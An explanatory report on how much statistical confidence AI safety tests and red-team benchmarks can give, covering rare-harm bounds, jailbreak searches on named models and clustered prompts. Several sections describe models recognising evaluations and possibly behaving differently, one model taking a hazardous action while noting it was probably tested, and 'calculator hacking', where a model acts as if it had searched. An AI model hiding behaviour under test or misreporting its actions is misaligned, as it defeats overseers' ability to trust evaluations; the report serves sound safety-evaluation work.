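1. It puts the favourable probability, θ, exactly at ε. Of all the rates from zero to ε, this is the one that makes a clean test least likely, so the favourable case gains as little as possible.
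2. It puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above p. Of all the unacceptable rates, this is the one that makes a clean test most likely.

The odds that the system meets the limit are then at least

θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n

An assessor who is 50% sure that the failure rate is at most 1% needs 72 clean prompts to become 95% sure that it is within a 5% limit, compared with 58 under a flat prior. If the assessor is instead 50% sure that the rate is at most 4%, the number rises to 282, because the test has to distinguish 4% from 5%.

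Kaur's two-rate calculation is a case of this formula. A conservative assessor who was 50% sure that the harm rate was at most 0.5%, and wanted odds of 100 to 1 that it was below 1%, would need the published figure of 915 clean prompts. A flat prior would give the same odds after 459 clean prompts. The worst-case prior therefore doubles the size of the test, even though the flat prior starts with only a 1% probability that the system meets the limit.

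A developer can still state an optimistic belief under this method. An assessor who claims to be 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1% needs only 19 prompts without a failure to reach 95% probability of meeting the 5% limit. But the developer has to defend one statement instead of a whole curve, and cannot benefit from parts of the curve that nobody examined.

If the assessor has stated only that the rate is at most ε, the worst prior after a failure puts all the favourable probability on a rate of exactly zero. A single failure rules out that rate, so the probability of meeting the limit falls to zero. To avoid this, the assessor has to add another belief, such as a minimum plausible failure rate. For the system with 2 failures in 100, suppose the assessor is 50% sure that the rate is between 0.5% and 2.5%. The worst-case probability that it is below 5% is then 48%, slightly lower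 than before the test, while the flat prior gives 89% on the same counts. A bound this cautious protects against a bad prior, but the team gains almost no confidence from its testing.

Which prior is worst also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing (2020)*, which extends the method to tests with a few failures, warns that assessors can go wrong if they misunderstand this. The prior above is the worst case for the probability of meeting the limit, but it assumes that an inadequate system misses the limit only slightly, which is close to the best case for a team worried about the total number of failures.

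*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor assign a probability to one failure making the next more or less likely, instead of assuming independent trials. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a form of staged release that sets a conservative bound on the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. Each period of safe operation then supports a stronger prediction for the next. The paper also cites studies that used conservative Bayesian inference to identify cases in which road testing could not feasibly demonstrate the reliability required of self-driving cars.

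## Harms too rare for testing to certify

Under conservative Bayesian inference, a test can only add to what the assessor already believed. Sceptics argue that for very rare and severe harms, no feasible number of tests can meet a sensible threshold, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the assessor's prior belief. They conclude that a developer should not offer a clean test result as proof of safety.

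Suppose a service will handle a billion requests, and the developer wants at least a 90% chance that none of them leads to a catastrophe. The catastrophe rate must then be below about one in 9.5 billion requests. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 28 billion trials without a catastrophe to show this with 95% confidence. For the same probability and confidence level, the test has to be about 28 times as large as the use it covers at any scale.

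### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago, since civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

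They ask what an observer with no prior opinion can conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the probability of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must have been nearly that confident before testing began.

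In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much running extra copies would shorten testing. If the chance of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, a single copy runs for 1.1 million years on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure still takes 114 years on average.

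Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the faults found in six experimental programs and extended it to the required reliability. Finding the last fault that needed removal would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair removes a smaller share of the risk. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

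Butler and Finelli also describe an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. The number of inputs determines how much a test can show, and hours matter only because they limit that number. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the same standard takes 16 days of testing. The exception may also apply to some hazards in language models. If only one in 10,000 of the billion requests is relevant to the hazard, the developer needs 2.8 million clean trials on relevant requests instead of 28 billion on ordinary ones. That may be practical when software writes the prompts and grades the replies, provided that the developer can tell which requests are relevant.

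Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment, and whatever judges the outputs, can be trusted to that standard. They also rejected the claim, which others had attributed to them, that testing can never support a failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

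### What 271 million driverless miles show

Self-driving cars have now driven far enough to check an argument of this kind against experience. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. For human drivers in the United States, they used rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

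| Goal, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the zero-failure formula. The second uses the relative margin of error of a count x, which is about 1.96/√x. A 20% margin therefore requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the smallest mileage listed for deaths and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles.

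Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. That is almost exactly the smallest mileage RAND gives for deaths. If no one had died, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. But *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo's statistics include crashes regardless of who caused them, so this death counts. If it was the only one, the upper bound rises to 1.75. The mileage therefore can't show that the cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, although they may well do so.

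The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable roads. Auto.cz reports this as a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the human rate is exact, a count of 3 gives a 95% interval of about 85% to 99% for the reduction. An earlier Waymo paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

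An independent study supports the direction of these results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 64 crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and less well equipped, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic braking.

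Waymo's record doesn't refute the RAND argument, because the company drove most of those miles after it had begun carrying the public. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", since 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A fleet that size on public roads is already mass use, and Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place.

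The calculation assumes that the car and its driving conditions don't change, which Strigini concedes is rarely true. But changes usually make old miles less relevant, so the required mileage is an optimistic minimum. Strigini also notes that another RAND report favoured adopting self-driving cars early rather than waiting, despite the uncertainty, to reach a safer future sooner. Early users would then bear a risk for the benefit of later ones.

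### The weight of a clean result

Kaur applies a similar argument to red-team tests, but reaches a less sceptical conclusion. For a clean run of n prompts, the likelihood ratio Λ that multiplies the odds of elevated risk is

Λ = ( (1 − p) / (1 − r × p) )^n

where p is the elevated harm rate and r is the acceptable rate as a share of p. Kaur usually sets r to one half. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and an elevated rate of 1%, Λ is 0.073, so a clean run makes elevated risk about 14 times less likely relative to acceptable risk. With an elevated rate of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of elevated risk only from 50% to 44%.

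Turning the formula round gives the lowest rate at which a clean result can be informative. If a team can afford N independent trials and wants to multiply the odds by τ or less, the elevated rate must be at least about

−ln(τ) / ( N × (1 − r) )

With 100,000 trials, testing can halve the odds only for rates above about 1.4 in 100,000. It can reduce the odds a hundredfold, as Kaur's cautious regulator requires, only for rates above about 9 in 100,000. Kaur proves in two theorems that some feasible number of prompts is enough above this boundary, but that no feasible number is enough below it, however varied the prompts are.

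The figure of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about budgets. A developer with automated grading could probably run more, but making the prompts independent is harder. If prompts come in families of 25 variants with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 100,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 29,000 independent ones.

A system with a harm rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of a clean run, meaning no harms in n trials. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. The table gives this probability for five of the eight suites that Kaur audited and, for comparison, for two larger tests. Its last column gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm rate after a clean run.

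| Test | Prompts | Clean run if the harm rate is 1% | If 0.1% | If 0.01% | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 1.19% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 0.14% |
| Larger test | 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 0.03% |
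| Larger test | 100,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.003% |

A system that causes harm on one in 1,000 prompts would pass AdvBench without a failure 59.4% of the time. To keep the chance of false certification below 5% for a harm rate of 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a rate of one in 100,000, it needs 299,572, more than 100 times as many as the largest suite has.

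The audit is a calculation from the number of prompts in each suite, since Kaur assumes the same harm rates for all of them. Two of the eight suites do not measure harmful replies. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight in support of the same kind of claim. Without SafetyBench, the largest suite in the table is AdvBench.

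### Halving a rate and bounding it

Some of Kaur's figures are demanding because the test has to distinguish a harm rate from half that rate. Showing only that the rate is below a limit is easier. For a limit of 1%, 299 prompts with no harm are enough at 95% confidence. Evidence of similar strength for distinguishing two rates would cut the odds that the system has the elevated rate, rather than the acceptable one, by a factor of twenty. If the elevated rate is 1%, this takes 332 prompts with no harm when the acceptable rate is a tenth of the elevated one, 595 when it is half, and about 2,970 when it is nine tenths.

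The choice of one half therefore only doubles the size of a clean test, which makes little difference when existing suites are a hundred times too small. The choice matters much more when a team compares two models that both fail sometimes. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model, about 12 times the number needed to bound the rate below 1%. A developer could reasonably say that AdvBench is too small to show a halving of the harm rate but large enough to show a rate below 1%. For harms that occur once in 100,000 prompts, AdvBench is too small to show either.

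Kaur also argues that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides evidence 1.4 times as strong as a single harmful reply does. But a system with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful replies in 520 prompts, so finding only one is also evidence of safety. Below a rate of about 0.27%, one harmful reply becomes evidence of elevated risk, and below about 0.13%, it is stronger evidence than a clean run. At a rate of 0.01%, one harmful reply nearly doubles the odds of elevated risk, while a clean run reduces them by less than 3%.

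### No universal jailbreaks in 1,500 attempts

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests the security of AI models, tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area such as biology or cybersecurity. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5.

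If the random attempts were independent draws from the same process, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.3%, or about one in 334. Random search found 18 universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is a rate of 1.8% if each came from a separate attempt. A model with that rate would have less than a one in ten million chance of showing none in 1,000 attempts, so the two stronger models are clearly harder to break by this method.

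The bound is still a weak guarantee against an attacker, who needs only one success. If the true rate were 0.3%, another 1,000 random attempts would have a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The bound also applies only to attacks produced by the same random process, and FAR.AI left out some of the more complex and expensive kinds.

The 500 expert-guided attempts do not support a bound of this kind. Experts choose what to try, often based on what has already failed, so the attempts are neither independent nor drawn from a defined population, and there is no long-run rate to estimate from them. Adding them to the random attempts would give an upper bound of 0.2% for 1,500 trials, but that figure would have no clear meaning. The expert search found 385 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 231 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its failure to find any in the other two models is still valuable evidence,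 although a binomial formula can't quantify it.

### Better elicitation and a positive control

Kaur answers the sceptics by proposing tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a red-team campaign elicits the harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that fails to elicit it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A passive test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence at an elevated rate of 0.1%. Three failed campaigns would satisfy the regulator who wants the odds reduced a hundredfold.

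A high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make a campaign's failure strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure of the campaign that better distinguishes the two. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and no one has measured them for a published method.

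To measure the first percentage, a team needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. To measure the second, it needs an acceptable model. If the team runs 20 campaigns against each and succeeds in 18 against the positive control and 2 against the acceptable model, the observed rates are 90% and 10%. Using the 95% bounds instead gives 72% and 28%, and the regulator then needs five failed campaigns rather than three. Each trial is a whole campaign, restarted by a different operator or from a different random seed. A hundred prompts within one campaign count as one trial because each is adapted to the last reply.

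This method relies on the assumption that the campaign would work as well on the new model, if it were unsafe, as on the control. That assumption would be false if the new model could recognise a test and hide the behaviour. The method also provides different evidence from a passive test. Failed campaigns are evidence that a skilled tester cannot bring out the harm, but they do not measure how often it would occur in a billion ordinary requests.

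### Extrapolating from near misses

Grading one reply per prompt as safe or unsafe does not show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce the behaviour being tested. It fits an extreme-value distribution, the kind of curve hydrologists use to predict record floods, to these probabilities and forecasts how the risk will grow once the model handles many more queries.

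As a simplified example, suppose that out of 1,000 test prompts, 100 have an elicitation probability above 0.01%, ten are above 0.1%, one is above 1%, and the other 900 carry practically no risk. If the team sampled one reply to each, it would see no failures more than 90% of the time, and in that case its upper bound would be 0.3%. But the number of prompts falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in risk. If that pattern continues, about one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above 10%, and the overall failure rate is about one in 11,000. Half of that rate comes from prompts riskier than nearly all of those in the test.

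The forecast is about 30 times lower than the bound, but it depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data. Suppose one query in 20,000 belongs to an unusual type that always triggers the behaviour. The team would miss this type in 95% of its 1,000-prompt tests, and the true failure rate would be about 50% higher than the forecast. Measuring a probability of 0.01% also takes tens of thousands of replies to one prompt, unless the team can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.

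The method also requires test queries that resemble future ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests taking them from past use or a small public trial. It says the method could be improved by adding uncertainty estimates and a check on whether the test queries capture the tail. A team could use a forecast without an interval to plan monitoring, but not to satisfy a rule that requires a confidence bound.

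The alternative is to search for failures directly, as FAR.AI did. According to the paper, a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Searching and forecasting rely on different assumptions, so a team that can do both has some protection if one set of assumptions is wrong.

### Evidence from outside the test

If testing cannot provide enough confidence, a developer can add evidence about how it built the system. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that this helps less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short, even if it resembles the earlier products as closely as they resemble one another. Few developers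 have built ten systems shown to meet an extreme safety standard.

Layering filters can make missed harmful requests rarer, but testing each filter separately doesn't show how much rarer. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful request in 1,000, a rate a team can check with about 3,000 prompts per filter. If the filters failed independently, both would miss only one request in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. If all the misses come from the hardest 1% of requests, and each filter independently misses a tenth of those, both miss one request in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate predicted by full independence.

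A good development record combined with a long clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini calculated that the gain is not dramatic. By 2011 they were putting more weight on evidence that a system has no fault of a certain kind, which is a different claim from having a low failure rate. For AI, the equivalent could be evidence that a model lacks the knowledge or the access to cause a harm. Such evidence would support a stronger claim than any number of refusals testers could practically collect, provided they have not underestimated what the model can do.

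When all the evidence together cannot show that a system meets its safety requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options: deploy the system while admitting that confidence in its safety is limited, decline to deploy it, or openly set a less demanding requirement. They regard lowering the requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

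## Which questions and which users the interval describes

A developer that states a safety requirement also has to say which requests it covers. Suppose a team sends 100 prompts to a system five times each, and the system answers 98 of them safely every time and the other two unsafely every time. The safety rate on these 100 prompts is 98%, with very little uncertainty. The repeats add almost no information about other prompts of the same kind, for which the 95% Wilson interval is still 93.0% to 99.4%. The results put no bounds on the safety rate for requests that users will send after release, unless the team assumes something about how those requests relate to the test prompts.

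A system's failure rate on a test can be far lower than its failure rate in real use. Kaur gives an extreme case, in which all the failures come from a type of request that makes up nearly all real use and almost none of the test. A bound on failures in real use therefore requires an assumption about how the test relates to that use. The team might assume, for example, that for at least 90% of real requests, the system's underlying failure rate is the same as on the test. With 2 failures in 100 test prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound for those requests is 6.2%. If the system failed on all the others, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 6.2% + 10%, or 15.6%. Adding test prompts could not bring this bound below 10%.

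### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In the NIST publication AI 800-3, released in February 2026, Keller and colleagues define "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. A simple average estimates both, but the standard errors differ. Let B be the variance between questions and W the average variance within a question. With n questions and K replies to each, the standard errors are:

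Benchmark accuracy: √( W / (nK) )

Generalized accuracy: √( (B + W/K) / n )

The benchmark formula omits B because the questions are fixed. The table applies both formulas to the earlier example of 100 prompts, in which one in ten has a 20% chance of producing an unsafe reply and the others have no chance.

| Replies per prompt | 95% margin for these 100 prompts | 95% margin for all similar prompts |
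|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.5 points | ±2.7 points |
| 5 | ±1.1 points | ±1.6 points |
| 50 | ±0.4 points | ±1.2 points |

Benchmark accuracy is the right target if a regulator has listed the exact requests a system must refuse, or if a developer wants to check that an update has not broken anything. A claim about harmful requests in general needs at least generalized accuracy. Miller's formulas estimate this, but nobody draws benchmark questions at random from a larger population. In practice, "similar questions" means roughly the questions the same writers would have produced if they had kept writing.

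Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a set of science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares interval widths on GPQA-Diamond. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave much wider intervals than necessary because it includes the variation between questions. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula was valid but gave the widest intervals. Running more trials per question narrowed these intervals, and using a mixed model narrowed them further. The point estimates were similar throughout. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore correctly report that one model beat another on the test without having shown that it would do better on new questions.

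The mixed model separates the difficulty of a question from the randomness of the replies. In its simplest form, a model with ability a answers question i correctly with probability p, where

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − dᵢ

The difficulty dᵢ varies between questions, usually following a normal distribution. Results on the same question also vary between runs, since a model with p = 0.8 still fails one time in five. NIST compares the two kinds of variation using two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. The reverse was true when they judged whether an argument was logically valid. Writing more questions would therefore do most to narrow the interval for the table problems, while repeated replies would help more with the logic problems.

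Assuming that prompt difficulty follows a normal curve is riskier for safety tests, because rare failures come mostly from the hardest prompts. Suppose a system has a 0.25% chance of failing on a typical prompt, and difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. The average failure rate is then about 1.4%, and the hardest 2% of prompts cause more than a third of all failures. A test of 100 prompts would include about two prompts that hard, too few to check whether the curve fits them. NIST acknowledges that mixed models rely on more assumptions than simple averages, though they also offer some ways to check those assumptions.

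An interval can also have a narrower target than benchmark accuracy. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and estimates the average over those 4,400 runs. With a budget of 1,100 outputs, the evaluator runs every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely differ, the unseen runs probably match the seen ones, and the interval can be narrow. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, this reduced the interval's width by a median of 30.6% compared with picking runs at random. The 95% guarantee covers only the planned runs, not new tasks.

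### Prompts that come in families

Safety teams often write many prompts from a few templates, and results within such a family are related. Miller corrects the standard error for this:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same family. If scores within a family tend to be high or low together, the products are positive on average and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

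The correction roughly tripled the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Those questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the increase in the standard error. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and by a factor of only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test.

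To plan a test, a team can use the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, or 29% of the nominal sample. Those 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates. However many versions the team writes of each, the effective sample size cannot exceed 40/0.1, or 400.

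If all 1,000 replies are safe, treating them as independent gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Using the effective sample size in the same formula gives 1.0%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family. With ρ = 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.6%. The team can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same and the clustered standard error is zero, so the team has to take ρ from an earlier test or assume a cautious value.

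### The Claude 2 example

Several replies to one prompt also form a family of related results. For the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and 4 of the prompts were flagged. If the prompts are independent, this gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of similar prompts that would be flagged.

The card does not give the number of harmful replies, so the exact rate per reply is unknown. If one harmful reply was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful replies. Kaur notes that, according to the card, about half the replies to one of these prompts were affected. That means two or three replies, which narrows the total to between 5 and 18, or 0.3% to 1.1% of all 1,640 replies. If Anthropic instead flagged prompts by their average score, some unflagged prompts could have drawn harmful replies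 too, and the upper figure would be too low. The number of harmful replies to each prompt would have given the exact rate and allowed an estimate of ρ.

The rate that matters depends on the user. The rate per reply applies to someone who asks once. But a user trying to get a harmful answer can resend the same prompt, and a prompt that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries. For that user, the share of prompts that ever succeed is the better guide.

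Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* describes the company's red-team test as using "a large representative set of harmful prompts". A set of prompts can only be representative of some population, such as requests from real users or attacks devised by testers, and the failure rates for those two could be very different.

### Attack benchmarks and ordinary requests

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by counting shared words and phrases and by using a neural network to compare meanings. The benchmark requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another, but about 0.06 with the real queries.

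This confirms that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but their designers never intended them to. Any collection on a single theme would probably look similar, and a difference in wording doesn't show how much the failure rate differs. Kaur also points out that the comparison omits the people whom attack benchmarks are meant to imitate. The benchmarks may closely resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

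A developer may need separate rates for attackers and ordinary users. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the system fails on 5% of attacks and 0.01% of ordinary requests. The overall failure rate is about 0.015%, and two thirds of the failures involve ordinary users. A team that tested only attacks would report 5%, hundreds of times the overall rate, and would miss all the failures involving ordinary users. If attackers cause far more serious harm, the 5% may still be the more important figure.

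### Systems that recognise a test

Even with realistic topics, a test can mislead if the system recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. Current models are good at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Newer models did better within each closed-source family, so the latest releases are probably even better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

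A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently during one. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour by sending 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average, but it raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

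These shifts are larger than the sampling error in many safety tests. The models became more cautious both when told they were being graded and when told the situation was real. This is evidence that a safety rate depends on how the prompt describes the situation, but it does not show that the models behave well only when tested. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous robot-control tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, or obvious hazards may have prompted both suspicion and care. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes, and in one episode the model noted that it was probably in a test and took the hazardous action anyway.

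If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, more testing narrows the interval without making the estimate more accurate. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises every test prompt and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, the team will measure a failure rate of about 1%, but the rate in use will be 4.8%. With 10,000 test prompts, the 95% interval would be about 0.8% to 1.2%.

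One developer checks whether its model recognises tests by counting how often the model mentions being tested. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this rate was the same in most safety tests as in real traffic, but higher in jailbreak tests. The check would miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

### What ten prompts can support

A team that cares only about the score on a fixed benchmark may be able to skip most of it. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They used a method from human exams that resembles NIST's mixed model. The chance that a model with ability θ gives the desired reply to item j is

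P = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)) )

where bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information from an item is aⱼ² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. An item that a model passes half the time is about 13 times as informative as an equally sharp one that it passes 98% of the time. An adaptive test estimates θ after each reply and picks the most informative item next.

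On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the whole benchmark. The estimated rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

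Ten items can place a new model roughly among those already tested, but they are too few for accepting it at a high threshold. Even a fixed 25-item test of how strictly models refuse had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, more than the 3-point gap between a 98% safe system and a 95% threshold. A binomial bound doesn't apply to the adaptive test because its items are not a random sample. The estimate instead relies on the same items being hard for the new model as for earlier ones. The researchers also discarded items on which every model had the same result, since these can't help rank the models. As a result, the test can't show whether a new model complies with a request that all 192 models refused, which a safety team would want to know.

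The study also casts doubt on treating all safety prompts as one population. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. An average over all three depends on how many prompts of each type it includes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that a shorter test can reproduce a benchmark score but does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

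Short tests are better suited to detecting change. Over two months, one hosted model's scores changed on 33.6% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, while the researchers expected about 2% to change by chance. An interval from the earlier test would have described a system that users could no longer reach under that name.

### Sampling from real use

A developer can settle what an interval describes by naming the target population, sampling from it, and comparing the prediction with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues did this for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a new one. An automated grader counted failures of 20 types, and after release the team applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

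The interval describes use of ChatGPT by people who allow OpenAI to use their data, except for business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It also leaves out software built on OpenAI's models, so a bank that builds its own assistant on the same model would need to sample its own customers' requests.

The predictions differed from the later rates by a factor of 1.75 on average. When a failure rate changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The team also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

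Sampling error cannot explain a miss of that size. Even with only 100,000 conversations, two failures would give a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 7.2 per 100,000. The main cause seems to have been that the simulated environment, including its tools, did not match the real one. Without that mismatch, the largest error for any failure type would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers found the fault only because they checked the prediction after release.

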